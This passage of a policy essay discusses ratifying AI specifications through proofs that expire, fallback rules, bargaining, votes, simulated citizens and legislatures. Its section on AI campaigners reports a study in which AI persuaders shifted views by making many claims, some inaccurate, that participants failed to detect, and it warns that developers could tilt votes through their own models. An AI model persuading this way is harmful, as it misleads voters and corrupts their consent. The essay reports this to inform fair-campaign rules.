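A proof covers one system. When the developer replaces the model, the verifier has to show that the new one meets the specification, but voters don't need to vote again if the specification stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues expect later proofs to require fewer resources, because developers can reuse the specification and the methods.

Proofs also age, since they depend on a world model that can become inaccurate. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note, a guarantee that holds in the model for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

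(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the daily chance is 1 in 10,000, this falls to about 96 per cent after a year and 90 per cent after three. They suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

The voters' approval should expire too, but less often. A proof might last six months, and the voters' approval three or four years, about as long as one of the actors' contracts. The developer should need an earlier vote to change a principle or a risk limit, or to use the system for something new.

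The choice of fallback rule affects how voters and bargainers behave, as the setter model showed. The candidates have different drawbacks:

- No deployment is the natural choice for a system that is not yet in use. Voters who badly want the system would then approve almost any rule for it, while a cautious safety group might prefer the vote to fail. For a system people already rely on, stopping suddenly can be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's controller, which needs a backup that can bring the car to a safe state.
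- The last approved rule gives neither bargainer much to gain from a No if the new deal is similar. It does not exist at the first vote, and it may fit a new model badly. A rule for screening DNA orders would not cover a system that also designs sequences.
- The developer's own rule would usually be looser than the deal, so the developer would have a reason to want a No.

The last approved rule is the best fallback for a renewal, provided it also expires. For a first vote, a regulator could set the terms of a small trial before the bargaining starts, and the trial would run for a fixed period if the vote failed. People would keep some access to the system, and neither bargainer would control its terms.

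### Counting preferences twice

Even after a formula has combined everyone's preferences, a vote can show that something went wrong. The Nash solution never leaves a party worse off than at the disagreement point. If the voters are the people whose preferences went into the calculation, and the fallback if they vote No is the disagreement point used in the calculation, none of them has a reason to vote No. A No result would therefore mean that the procedure recorded their preferences wrongly, somebody misreported their preferences, the fallback was not what the calculation assumed, or the campaign misled people.

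Recording errors are a real possibility, because Bell and colleagues' method scores principles that a language model has summarised and that the people they came from have never seen. The researchers warn against treating the scores as a sign of support.

A vote is a weak test for such errors, however. If the procedure records someone's ideal strictness as 0.3 when it is really 0.6, she will still prefer a deal at 0.3 to a fallback of 0.2, and so vote for it. Showing her the recorded value and asking her to correct it would catch the mistake with much less effort. Organisers should do this before anyone computes the bargain, then use the vote to check for any errors that remain.

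The objection has more force if the procedure weights groups by population. A large group would then have more influence on the deal and more votes to reject it. Giving each group equal weight in the bargain would limit this advantage.

### Protecting minorities from the vote

Most voters will not have taken part in the calculation, so a majority of them can reject a deal that protects a minority. Voting on the package as a whole at least prevents them from deleting the minority's clause and keeping the rest. But if the fallback suits the majority, it can reject the whole package, and the minority loses what the bargaining rule guaranteed it.

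One remedy is to test for minority objections before the bargaining. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which Brill co-wrote, studies which options a society should rule out. Each person rates the options and says which are acceptable. A simple threshold would keep every option that, say, half the people accept, however strongly the other half objects.

The "disapproval veto core" lets a group block an option that all its members find unacceptable, as long as they agree that enough of the other options are better. Smaller groups must agree on a larger number of better options. With ten possible specifications, a quarter of the voters can block one if there are at least eight others that they all prefer to it. A group can therefore exclude only options near the bottom of its list, and anyone can see which group excluded what. A refined version also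 considers how many people approve of the option a group wants to block.

Dong and colleagues tested several such rules on five datasets, including elections and judgements about ethical AI. Rules that lacked minority protection in theory also lacked it in practice. The researchers stop at a list of acceptable options and leave the choice among them to a later stage. Nash bargaining could be used to make that choice, and a vote could then ratify it, though they do not propose this combination.

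### People with no common electorate

A widely used AI system affects people in nearly every country, and those people have never agreed to vote together. A single worldwide count would give India and China more than a third of the votes. A vote among users would leave out people the system affects who don't use it, and Facebook's experience suggests few users would vote.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, think the most promising argument for letting the public decide how AI behaves is that the people who set a system's rules might otherwise coerce its users. The argument works only if a system's design can coerce people, which is more plausible when users have no alternative. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against an AI monopoly as well as public participation. If there were several systems to choose from,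 someone whose country never voted could at least avoid a rule she disliked, but she could still catch a disease that somebody made from DNA ordered abroad.

How a specification should be ratified depends on who bears the risk. If the harms affect only a system's users, each country could ratify separately, and the specification would apply only where it had passed. Countries that build their own models, as Beltoft and colleagues imagine Denmark doing, are the easiest place to start, because they already have an electorate and a government with a mandate. If the harms cross borders, governments could agree on a minimum standard that their legislatures ratify, and each country could adopt something stricter. A treaty cannot bind countries that refuse to ratify it, so some people would still be exposed to risks they were never asked about.

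### Forecasting the vote with simulated citizens

A simulated citizen is a language model that receives a description of a person and answers as that person might. Organisers could put a draft specification to thousands of them overnight, long before they could run a survey. This would help organisers find sentences in the summary that people are likely to misread.

Predicting the result is harder because simulated voters drawn from the same model can share the same mistake. With 10,000 of them, the margin of sampling error is only about one point, but adding more will not correct that mistake. Most polls before Colombia's plebiscite pointed to a comfortable Yes, but No won, so simulated voters that matched those polls would also have been wrong.

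The problem gets worse when negotiators use the simulation to choose among drafts. Suppose 20 drafts would each win 48 per cent of the real vote, and the simulation's error for each draft is typically about 3 points in either direction. On average, the draft that looks best will appear to win nearly 54 per cent, so negotiators who pick it will believe it will pass. A real survey of the chosen draft, with the fallback as the alternative, would correct this mistake.

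Simulation can also test a procedure. Beltoft and colleagues built a model in which citizens and a deliberating committee revise an AI constitution. When half the citizens acted in bad faith, the constitution stayed stable as long as people with good intentions held 75 per cent of the committee's seats. To rely on this result, real organisers would have to find such a committee.

Even an accurate forecast could not replace the vote, because predicting people's consent is not the same as obtaining it.

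### AI systems as campaigners

AI systems may also take part in the campaign. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

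Champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and done paid research, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human.

The number of claims the AI made seems to explain much of this. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. The total number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

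Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. This decline is less reassuring for a referendum than for public opinion in general, because campaigns peak just before people vote.

Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. If a campaign held such conversations with 1 per cent of all voters, all of them opponents, and changed the votes of 48 per cent of them, the Yes share would rise by almost half a percentage point, which would have been enough to reverse Colombia's result. A real campaign would probably achieve less, because the participants were volunteers in a paid study, they rated policies rather than voting on them, and an opposing campaign could use the same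 tools.

One difficulty with a vote on an AI specification is that a bargainer may own the most persuasive system. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Fair rules would bar the parties to the settlement from campaigning through their own assistants. They would also hold AI campaigners to messages of human length and speed, since that restriction removed the AI's advantage in the experiment. Labelling AI messages would probably do less, because earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labels did not make such messages less persuasive.

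Organisers could also hold a second, confirming vote six months after the first, when most of the effect of any single conversation should have worn off. But campaigning would start again, and AI systems can talk to the same people as often as those people will listen.

### Ratification by a legislature

A legislature avoids several of these problems. As with any settlement, its committees can call witnesses and identify a clause that needs changing. They can also wait for a new proof, which would be impractical in a referendum. AI systems can try to persuade legislators as well as voters, but there are only a few hundred legislators, and they have staff to check claims.

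The work could be divided so that each body decides the matters it understands. The law would contain the principles, the risk limits, the fallback and an expiry date. A regulator would maintain the formula and have the system verified against it. It would also have to show legislators the cases in which the formula and the law's summary conflict. Steingrüber and Baum also favour dividing the task. They suspect that neither experts nor the public alone can justify a system's rules, and describe arrangements in which people say what matters to them and experts add considerations or veto some.

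Legislators would approve no more of the formula than voters would, so the regulator's power over it needs a check. The legislature could have 60 days to block any change to the formula, but a change to a risk limit would need a full vote.

Legislative ratification also has weaknesses. A governing party may approve whatever its leaders have negotiated, as Santos's coalition did in Colombia, and companies can lobby legislators in private. A legislature also cannot claim that the public has consented directly. If a risk limit divides the country, legislators could refer that one question to voters, with the sample cases and the fallback on the ballot paper, and decide the rest of the specification themselves.
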